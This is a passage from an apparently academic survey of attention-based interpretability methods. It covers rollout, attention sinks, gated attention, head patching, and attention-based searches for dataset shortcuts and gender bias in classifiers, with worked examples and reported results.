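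Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this on a task where the right cue is known. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They ranked the words by attention and compared that ranking with one from a variant of leave-one-out that replaces each token with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it. The table gives the rank correlations.

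| Ranking by | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the plotted examples, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. The last layer, which people are most tempted to look at because it is nearest the output, gave a poor ranking.

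### Attention rollout

Rollout and flow are Abnar and Zuidema's own methods for following attention back to the input words. Rollout treats each weight as the share of information that passes along a link. It averages the heads in a layer, then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, giving the two equal shares:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

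Multiplying the matrices sums the contributions of every path from a word to a final position. The map is the row of the product, $R$, for the classification token.

Here is an invented case with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, "take" and "the".

| Attention from | To classification token | To "take" | To "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
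| Layer 1, "take" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "the" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last row is the raw map. It puts four times as much weight on "the" as on "take", which looks like a shortcut. But in the first layer, "the" took most of its information from "take". With the residual connections included, the first-layer rows become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the last row becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Rollout then gives "take" a weight of 0.31 and "the" a weight of 0.29.

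$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.31$$

and by the same sum "the" gets 0.29 and the classification token 0.40. The suspicious map has turned into a near tie.

The equal shares are only an assumption. If attention supplied a tenth of each new hidden state and the residual connection supplied the rest, the same calculation would give "take" 0.04 and "the" 0.09, reversing their ranking. The attention weights don't determine which split is right.

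Rollout's advantage in the table is also smaller than it first appears. Its best correlation, 0.71, is only slightly higher than the 0.69 that raw attention reaches in the first layer. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with input gradients, rollout scored 0.54 and raw attention 0.53, while flow reached 0.61. Flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could pass from a word to the output. The computation grows with the fourth power of the sentence length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by sixteen.

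On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT tested on film-review sentiment, every method did badly. The correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout's small improvement over raw attention does not justify trusting the map.

For a given input, rollout also produces the same map for every possible output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it estimates what reaches the classification token regardless of which class scores highest. For a robot command, the maps for Taking and Bringing would be identical, so they would be little help in explaining why the parser confused the two.

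Attention in large language models is also harder to read because most of them are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens therefore have more paths to the output. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, two layers of rollout still give the first token 0.32 of the last token's map and the second 0.24. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can see.

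*AtMan* (2023) introduced an alternative to rollout that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. In a comparison on decoders, it scored a mean average precision of 73.7 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, while an adapted version of rollout scored 23.1. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still finds rollout useful, but takes it to describe only propagation through attention, not what happens to the hidden states.

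### Weighting attention by what it transmits

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and a large weight on a tiny vector transmits very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the product. Leaving out small constant terms, a head's contribution to token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W^V W^O$$

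where $W^V$ produces the values and $W^O$ is the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. Their score for token $j$ is the length of the vector it sends, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. A token with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.06, well below a token with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 1.

In BERT this makes a large difference for some tokens. The separator, the classification token, commas and full stops receive large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that they mostly contribute little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tend to be offset by short vectors. This explains an older observation that changing the weights on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

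They found that more frequent words tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. Frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). So BERT reduces the influence of common words mainly through shorter vectors, which a map of the weights doesn't show. Someone who finds "the" highlighted in a BERT map should check the length of its vector before suspecting the training data.

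Length is still an imperfect measure, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a long vector may point in a direction that the next layer does not use. The hidden states are also as mixed as before.

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues later extended the analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows it. They found that mixing between tokens in BERT-style models affects the hidden states less than researchers had assumed. This suggests that rollout's equal shares overstate attention's contribution, and that the second version of the three-token example may be more realistic.

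### Attention sinks

In many language models, most of the attention weight goes to a token that carries no meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker at the beginning of the text.

The softmax makes some form of attention sink hard to avoid, because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Where the weight goes has little to do with meaning, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist in sequences of random tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually small keys and values. Its key still points in a direction that matches the other tokens' queries, so the token attracts weight, but it passes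 on little because its value is small.

Readers can easily mistake an attention sink for a shortcut. If a model without a start marker reads "robot please take the mug to the sink", most of the weight may fall on "robot" because it comes first, which could look as if the model had learned a shortcut based on that word. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. One check is to move "robot" elsewhere in the sentence. If the weight stays on the first position, the map is not evidence that the model relies on that word.

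Attention sinks can also make a model look better than it is. Most of the commands that Mensio and colleagues print begin with their lexical unit (LU), so a decoder that always put its attention weight on the first word would score well for LU-alignment on those commands, even if it had learned no Frame Semantics.

Leaving the sink out of the plot creates a different problem, because rescaling the remaining weights makes small differences look like strong preferences. If the start marker has 80% of the weight, a word with 4% would appear to have 20%.

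### Why sinks arise

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit mixing between tokens. Repeated mixing in a deep network would make all hidden states alike, but a head that attends to the start marker mixes almost nothing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the hidden states without the start marker.

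They also describe a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector. The head seems to work like an if-else statement whose "else" branch does nothing, so its weight on the start marker is a sign that it is idle.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the ordinary model, 46.0% of heads attended strongly to a sink. Another version had a gate, a set of multipliers computed from the current hidden state that can turn down a head's output. With this gate, the share fell to 4.5% and the model predicted text equally well. A gate with fixed multipliers reduced the share only to 42.2%. The heads evidently need a way to switch off for particular inputs, and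 they use the sink for this when they have no input-dependent gate.

The two accounts disagree somewhat about long texts. Barbero and colleagues expect training on longer contexts to strengthen sinks. But when Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, the share of sink heads fell to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant text. Sinks may have no single explanation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in that model to a particular set of components and observed that other models have sinks despite lacking some of those components.

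Some sinks do more than let an attention head stay inactive. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as one would expect if they kept the head's output small. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of normal length and sent the same information to every patch. Both kinds appear as the same bright stripe on an attention map, so deleting every sink as noise would also remove some that carry information the model uses.

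### Newer architectures

Gates have since moved from experiments into production models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate after each attention head of a 15-billion-parameter model. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. When heads shared a gate, the average was still 30.1%, so each head needs its own.

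Other designs change the softmax so that weights need not add up to 1. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists learnable biases and changes to pretraining. According to *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), Softpick, a replacement for softmax, works without an attention sink and nearly matches softmax in small models, but falls behind in larger ones.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe Kimi K3, a model that combines gates with a fixed-size running summary, which replaces softmax attention in 69 of its 93 layers. They found no published sink measurements for it at its full length of a million tokens. In their own models of about one million parameters, adding a gate did not reproduce the published effect, but changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink.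 Models that small may behave differently, although *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates weaken sinks throughout training.

These designs make attention maps cleaner but not necessarily easier to interpret. In the gated model of Qiu and colleagues, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates suppress most of what the heads produce. A head could put 0.9 of its weight on "take", which would look ideal on the map, yet contribute almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. Interpreting such a model therefore requires reading the gates as well as the maps. In Kimi K3, about three-quarters of the layers produce no softmax map.

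### Did the word count for or against the output?

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supported or opposed the output. Suppose a parser outputs the label Taking for "inspect the red shoes", with a large weight on "inspect". It may have misread the verb as evidence for Taking, which would be a failure to learn the word. Or the verb may have counted against Taking, but less than the other words counted for it, which looks more like a shortcut. The attention maps would be the same in both cases.

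Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations give a score the wrong sign. They used leave-one-out to remove the input part with the largest score, and counted a violation if the score was positive but removing the part raised the probability of the predicted label. They averaged over three ways of removing a part, since any one might produce an odd input.

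One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient. The gradient is negative when more attention to the word would make the label less likely. Liu and colleagues also tried the gradient's sign and size separately. The table shows the share of violations for business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
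| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

If the most-attended part were equally likely to support or oppose the label, the rate would be 50%, so raw attention does better than chance, but not by much. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the missing sign, but their figures suggest that it explains about half of the problem. Multiplying by the size of the gradient adds no sign, yet on Yelp it helps as much as adding the sign does, and on AG News it helps more, presumably because it picks out a different word that matters more.

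Rollout and norm-weighted attention can't be negative either, and norm-weighting did about as badly as raw attention in these tests. Even the gradient-based scores got worse as the networks got deeper. Like all simple gradients, they can also be zero where an input has already had its full effect, as described earlier.

### Switching heads off and patching them

Interventions on heads avoid some of these problems because they directly measure how changing a head affects the model's output. Ablation switches a head off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces a head's output with the one it produced for a different input.

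Patching could answer the question about "the" that the robot parser's maps leave open. In a transformer trained on the same commands, an experimenter would run "inspect the red shoes" and save the output of a head that attends mostly to "the". They would then run "take the red shoes", which differs only in the verb, and replace the head's output with the saved one. If the predicted frame shifts towards Inspecting, the head was passing on information about the verb, and its heavy attention to "the" was not a sign of dataset bias.

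Ablating heads gives less clear evidence because it has the same two weaknesses as leave-one-out. It creates hidden states that are unfamiliar to the model, and a head can look unimportant because other heads perform the same function. Switching off random heads as well provides a baseline for the first problem but doesn't solve the second.

Fesser and colleagues used interventions of this kind to distinguish their two types of sink, which they could not have done from the attention maps alone. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero made little difference to the final hidden states, but replacing it with an ordinary patch's value vector disrupted them. Removing the contribution of sinks that send shared information did make a difference.

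### A head that reads hospital labels

Hospital scanners often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, and earlier research showed that classifiers can use these marks instead of the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the heads responsible. They examined all 144 heads of a vision transformer and found one, the tenth in layer eight by their numbering, that put 0.346 of its attention on a single corner patch of one X-ray. Attention spread evenly over the 196 patches would be about 0.005 per patch, and no other head put more than 0.124 on any patch.

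Averaging attention across the layer's heads would have hidden this one. If the other eleven heads gave the corner patch the same attention as every other patch, the layer's average for the corner patch would be 0.03.

In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave the corner region more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image. To test whether the text in the corner was the cause, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered it with a grey square, but the square also drew the head's attention. They then filled the area with realistic texture copied from its surroundings. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the text draws the head's attention.

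Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether the head affects diagnoses by switching it off in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.340). When they also switched off two other focused heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532). They conclude that the network stores the label information redundantly in many components, so testing its outputs can't reveal the danger.

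The simpler explanation that the classifier doesn't use the text fits the results equally well. The texture experiment shows that the text affects the head, but redundancy concerns what happens between the head and the diagnosis. The test was also weak. Switching off the single head changed only ten diagnoses, about six in one group and four in the other, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

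The head probably does not show bias learned from an X-ray dataset. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found it in a model that had been trained on ordinary photographs and had never learned to diagnose. They call it a "corner-contrast detector", and sharp lettering on a dark background has high contrast. After they trained the whole model on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 images that had shown the pattern still did. They suggest that this training may reinforce the pattern, but the share of images showing it rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, or by two images, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell.

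A more direct test would remove the text and record the diagnosis instead of the attention. If removing the text changed the diagnosis but switching off the heads did not, redundancy would be a good explanation. If the diagnosis stayed the same without the text, the heads would be interesting but unimportant to the diagnosis.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) ran that kind of test on photographs of birds in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* In the training data, waterbirds nearly always appeared in front of water. The researchers pasted the same bird onto water and onto land and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. A vision transformer pretrained on 12.8 million images gave the same answer for 93.9% of the pairs, and one of the same design pretrained on 1.3 million did so for 71.9%. This test measures reliance on the background without an attention map, and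 the results fit the suspicion that models pretrained on less data rely more on shortcuts.

### The same tests in language models

Abnar and Zuidema's pronoun examples suggest a way to look for social bias in particular heads. The researchers gave BERT "The author talked to Sara about ___ book" and compared its probabilities for "his" and "her" with its attention to "author" and "Sara". Rollout and flow matched BERT's choice, while raw attention in the last layer did not. For "Mary convinced John of ___ love", only flow matched. Two sentences are weak evidence, but they show how much the apparent source of a gendered choice can depend on the method.

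Patching can test more precisely which heads affect the model's choice of pronoun. An experimenter could replace "author" with "nurse", save each head's output, and insert these outputs one at a time into the run with "author". If a head's output raises the probability of "her", that head carries information about the occupation that affects the pronoun. The experimenter would then need to check that switching off this head reduces the preference across many occupations, and that the model still correctly uses a name like "Sara".

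Attribution graphs extend this from single heads to the whole network. They trace an output back to the input tokens through intermediate features, which are patterns in the hidden states that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual construction holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so it can show that a head moved information about "nurse" to the pronoun, but not why the head attended to "nurse". Explaining the attention requires breaking down the match between query and key into features too. This second step matters for a suspected dataset bias because the bias may lie in which tokens a head attends to as much as in what information it moves.

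## Can attention find shortcuts that nobody has named in advance?

Attention weights can produce a list of suspicious words that nobody thought of beforehand, but the list mixes shortcuts with words the model is right to weight heavily. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a second dataset, edits to the text or human judgement.

### Words that stand in for gender

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used attention to look for words that reveal gender indirectly. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and removed the first sentence of each, which named the occupation. They trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One was a recurrent network that calculated attention in almost the same way as the robot parser.

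The simplest classifier, based only on which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test set but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse.

Deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr" hardly changed overall accuracy. It reduced the differences between men and women, but they remained large for some occupations. The remaining words still indicated gender, and a network trained to guess gender from them was right 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

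To find those words, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention weight that the gender network gave to each word across all the biographies. In repeated runs, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest totals. They then checked the same words in the occupation network. For every occupation, "women" got larger weights when that network was trained without names and pronouns than with them. The weights for "wife" and "husband" also increased, but by less.

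The search found words that nobody had listed, but the researchers first had to name gender as the concern. The rise in attention to "women" after "she" is deleted is also weaker evidence than it seems. The deletion frees the weight on "she" for the other words, so "women" would probably gain some even if the network didn't especially rely on it. Comparing its gain with that of a few neutral words would show how much of the rise is specific to "women".

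De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a counterfactual swap. They removed first names, exchanged "she" for "he" and so on, and checked whether the predicted occupation changed. It changed for 4.6% of biographies with the attention network, 5.5% with the word-occurrence classifier and 12.2% with a classifier that averages word vectors. This is good evidence that the classifiers used pronouns and titles. It doesn't confirm what the attention weights suggested about "women", because the swap didn't change that word. Changing "women" to "men" in the biographies without pronouns would have tested this.

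### From attention weights to a list of suspects

Wang and colleagues designed a search for shortcuts that doesn't require naming a concern, such as gender, in advance. They describe its three steps for a BERT classifier that labels reviews positive or negative.

1. **Rank the words by attention.** For each review, they take the last layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over the heads. A word with weight $a$ gets the signed score $\tilde a = a \cdot p_{pos}$ if the classifier predicts a positive label and $\tilde a = -a \cdot p_{neg}$ if it predicts a negative one, where $p$ is the probability of that label. The average over all occurrences of word $t$ is $\bar a_t$. With $c_t$ for the number of occurrences, the word's importance is

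$$\hat I_t = \log\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{u}\bar a_u} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

The second term is the penalty for rare words, and λ sets its strength.

2. **Compare two datasets.** They apply the same classifier to a second collection of reviews, rescale the importance scores in each collection to run from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words such as "good" should matter in both collections, so a large difference makes a word suspect.

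3. **Replace the suspects with synonyms.** "Delicious" also matters more in restaurant reviews than elsewhere, but for a good reason. They therefore replace each suspect with words of similar meaning and measure how much accuracy changes on the sentences that contain it. If accuracy hardly moves, they drop the word from the list.

The formula in the first step works only for words that lean towards the positive label, since a negative number has no logarithm. For the other label, one could reverse the signs and repeat the calculation.

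Here is an example with invented numbers. "Spielberg" occurs in 30 film reviews. In one of them it has an attention weight of 0.15 and the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.8, so the word's signed score is 0.12. Suppose its average score is also 0.12, and the averages for all words add up to 60. The word's share is then 0.002, whose natural logarithm is −6.21. With λ = 4, the penalty is 4/log(31), or 1.16, which gives an importance of −7.38. If importance in the film reviews runs from −15 to −5, the rescaled score is 0.76.

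| Word | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Difference | Accuracy change with synonyms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | not tested | genuine |
| heartfelt | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1 point | genuine, but specific to films |
| Spielberg | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 | −20 points | shortcut |

Only the last step tests the classifier's behaviour. In one of Wang and colleagues' real examples, a customer complains that a container let bread go stale. Changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. But the new sentence contains the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the classifier may have reacted to that.

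### Did the search find real shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge each step's top-ranked words. Three people saw each word in sample sentences and answered whether it determined the sentiment. If they said no, the word counted as a shortcut. The table shows the share of shortcuts among the top words.

| Reviews | Words judged | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After synonyms |
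|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Yelp | 50 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 50 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the film reviews, ranking words by attention alone put no shortcuts in the top ten. The highest-ranked words included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", which a good classifier should use. The later steps removed many such sentiment words and left words such as "sitcom" and "seal".

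This measure is limited because the workers judged the words, not the classifier's use of them. Most English words don't determine sentiment, so a list drawn at random from the dictionary would score close to 1.00. The rising figures show that the later steps remove sentiment words, but not that the classifier relies on the words that remain. Wang and colleagues report that the accepted words kept high importance scores, averaging 0.90 for the top ten on SST-2, but those scores come from the attention weights whose meaning is in question.

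The kitchen reviews have perfect scores but probably the least convincing shortcuts, which are words such as "utensils", "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". The classifier scored 98.22% on electronics reviews without any correction, even though these words rarely occur there, so it probably didn't depend heavily on them.

Replacing attention with integrated gradients in the first step made little difference. The share of shortcuts in the final top ten fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on SST-2 and from 0.60 to 0.50 on Yelp, a difference of one word each. In the top 50, integrated gradients did slightly better, with 0.34 against 0.32 on SST-2 and 0.60 against 0.56 on Yelp. Attention takes much less computation, so it's a reasonable choice for a first pass. But this measure depends so much on the words' meanings that it might not show which method describes the classifier better.

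A test on biographies of surgeons and physicians is more informative, because the right answer was known in advance. The biographies came from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, from which other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage classifiers to rely on gender. Six of the search's top ten words were gendered: "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his". The others were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". The top 50 contained nine of the twelve gendered words that the search was supposed to find.

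### What happened when the suspects were masked

Wang and colleagues then masked the shortcuts in the training data, the test data or both. The accuracies for the surgeon and physician biographies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Masked in | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test data | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training data | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
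| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking in training narrowed the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.48 points to 0.86, but lowered overall accuracy by 4.8 points. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell by 7.1 points, not because accuracy for men rose, though Wang and colleagues call the result a fairer model.

Masking the words in both training and test data is the cleaner test, because the classifier then never sees them. It kept almost all its accuracy and most of its gap. The search had missed some gendered words, and the classifier may also have picked up substitutes such as "husband". With masking only in training, the test data contained words that the classifier had never seen while training on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed something similar when a network trained without "she" gave the word a great deal of attention when it later appeared. They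 think the network's pretrained word vectors already contained information about "she". The small gap of 0.86 may therefore be partly due to the mismatch between training and test data.

The benefits for review classifiers were modest. Masking in both places raised accuracy from 71.45% to 72.82% for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews, but lowered it from 84.30% to 83.74% for one trained on film reviews and tested on electronics reviews. Masking in training corrected 24% of the original classifier's mistakes on kitchen reviews that contained shortcut words. Accuracy on all kitchen reviews with those words stayed at 99.15%, so the new classifier must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected. Retraining with random words masked would show how many of the corrections came from removing shortcuts.

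### Shortcuts the search can miss

The penalty for rare words is a problem in a small corpus. With λ = 4, a word that occurs twice loses 3.6 from its importance, whereas one that occurs 500 times loses 0.6. Importance is on a log scale, so the rare word needs an average attention score about 20 times as high as the common word's to rank equally. With λ = 10, the largest value Wang and colleagues tried, it needs one about 1,800 times as high. Changing λ from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the top 50 words, although they describe their method as not very sensitive to λ.

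Without the penalty, words that received high attention by chance would fill the top of the list. In a search of the robot parser's 526 commands, the penalty would lower the rank of words that occur two or three times, which are the most likely to match a frame by chance. "The" would stay on the list despite the penalty, but the comparison with a second dataset might remove it, since almost every collection of commands contains it.

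Even a rare word can mislead a model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put particular actors' names into about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, so that each name always appeared with the same label. When a name pointed to the wrong label in new reviews, average accuracy fell by 33 points.

A second dataset is often hard to find, and it helps only if it doesn't share the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this is rarely true when the bias comes from a common way of collecting data. A second set of biographies, for example, would probably link surgeons with men too. The datasets most similar to HuRIC would be other collections of short household commands, which might well also tend to have a verb followed by "the".

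The search also handles one word at a time, although Wang and colleagues suggest summing attention over phrases. A list of words would not properly describe a shortcut based on formal or casual writing style. For *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built datasets with seven kinds of shortcut, including writing style and the topics a review mentions. When they reversed the link between style and the rating of a Yelp review, BERT's accuracy was 19 points lower than when the link held.

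The synonym test would miss one of their other shortcuts. Any of 15 phrases such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking" could signal a high rating, and BERT lost 19 points when that link was reversed as well. Replacing "honestly" with "frankly speaking" would leave the prediction unchanged, so Wang and colleagues' last step would treat the word as genuine and drop it. The test works only if a shortcut depends on the exact word, but a pretrained model can learn a shortcut from a group of words with similar meanings.

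### Searching the dataset instead

Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the data before examining how any model uses them. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a visual tool that helps dataset creators do this. It lists patterns of one or two words, their parts of speech and their relative positions. For each pattern, it shows the coverage (the number of matching examples) and the productivity (the share of those examples that have the pattern's most common label).

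One of its users had helped create SpaCE2021, a Chinese dataset that tests whether models can tell if descriptions of space make sense. The creators had made many of the wrong descriptions by swapping words such as "inside" and "outside". Nine models averaged 69% on the test set, where always answering "false" scores 54%, and the creators thought the models' average was too high. The tool showed that a noun followed by "left" occurred in 143 examples, 87% of them with the same label. In the test set, all 15 matching examples had that label, and the models got 96% of them right.

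The tool also flagged a pairing of "two" and "in" that was unrelated to the task. The matching test examples were variants of one original sentence, and most had the same label. An attention map could have highlighted "two" in each example, but it would not have shown their common source, which is more useful to know for someone who can still change the dataset.

Jin and colleagues interviewed eight specialists, who all found the tool helpful for exploring shortcuts. Four of them also wanted to edit the data directly. The tool can estimate the effect of removing the examples that match a pattern, but it doesn't directly test whether models rely on the pattern. High accuracy on those examples might mean that the models use the pattern or that the examples are easy.

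Patterns can also be too easy to remove from the tool's filtered list. In CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one pattern with "will" nearly always went with the label "acceptable". Adding two ungrammatical sentences, such as "The men will all", to the development data removed the pattern from the list. The model had already finished training, so this didn't change what it had learned.

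Counting also flags many words as possible shortcuts. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied a Chinese dataset of question pairs, in which a model decides whether the two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three examples and at least 80% of those examples had the same label. Of the 58,230 words, 27% met this definition. Many of these are probably accidents, since a threshold of three examples includes very rare words.

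They then checked the models with LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence from the model's predictions on many altered copies of the text. Biased words ranked among the four most influential far more often than randomly chosen words did. This combination of counting and testing doesn't use attention, but it still can't distinguish a shortcut from a word that is legitimate evidence for the answer.

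*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a dashboard that picks sentence pairs that are hard for the model and whose nearest neighbours in the model's representations have a different label. A person compares each pair with its neighbours, guesses what misled the model and writes new examples with suggestions from GPT-3.

Exploring a model's errors in the dashboard can reveal shortcuts that a word list would miss. One premise described a wrestler jumping off the ring to hit a competitor, and the model wrongly concluded that two men were competing. Other errors suggested that the model treated any closely related sentence as entailed. Chan and colleagues found these patterns by using the dashboard themselves, so they are hypotheses about the model, not measurements of how often it makes such mistakes.

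### Recent searches in language models

Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to guess possible shortcuts. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. The researchers keep patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then apply the rewriting test described earlier. In natural language inference, this method found word overlap between the two sentences and the length of the hypothesis, neither of which is a word that attention could highlight.

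Their test on sentiment shows why the rewriting matters. Thirteen patterns in two sets of film reviews correlated strongly with a label and occurred often enough to test, so a search based on correlation alone would have flagged all of them as shortcuts. But removing any of them while keeping the review's meaning had no significant effect on BERT's predictions. The patterns were mostly words that express sentiment, so a classifier that understood the rewritten review should give the same answer.

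The method misses any writing style or topic that simple code can't detect, and it depends on which shortcuts the language model proposes. The rewrites also need checking, although 94 of 100 preserved the correct label in a manual audit.

Attention still has a place in newer searches, but usually with something added. Eshuijs and colleagues first select the heads whose output strongly favours one label. For each token $i$, they then multiply the attention weight by the label information that the head would pass on:

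$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{h} a_{T,i}^{h}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\big(x_i W_{VO}^{h}\big)$$

Here $a_{T,i}^{h}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the last position $T$ to token $i$, $x_i$ is the token's hidden state, and $W_{VO}^{h}$ maps $x_i$ to the vector the head transmits. LD measures how much more that vector favours one label than the other. Unlike raw attention, the score therefore has a sign and accounts for what the head transmits.

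This method separated the misleading actors' names from random names better than integrated gradients did. It did about as well as LIME overall, with a clearer gap between the two groups of scores, and needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 with the selected heads switched off. Switching them off changed accuracy with the original names by less than a point. But on ordinary reviews, the method highlighted both "good" and the rating "4/10", so someone still has to decide which is the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, in which case the method would attribute the prediction to the full stop.

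*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that words leave-one-out had flagged as distorting a model's predictions received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention on five benchmarks, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. But suppressing the words with the most attention, without the leave-one-out test, worked poorly. Although shortcut words may usually get a lot of attention, words the model needs do too.

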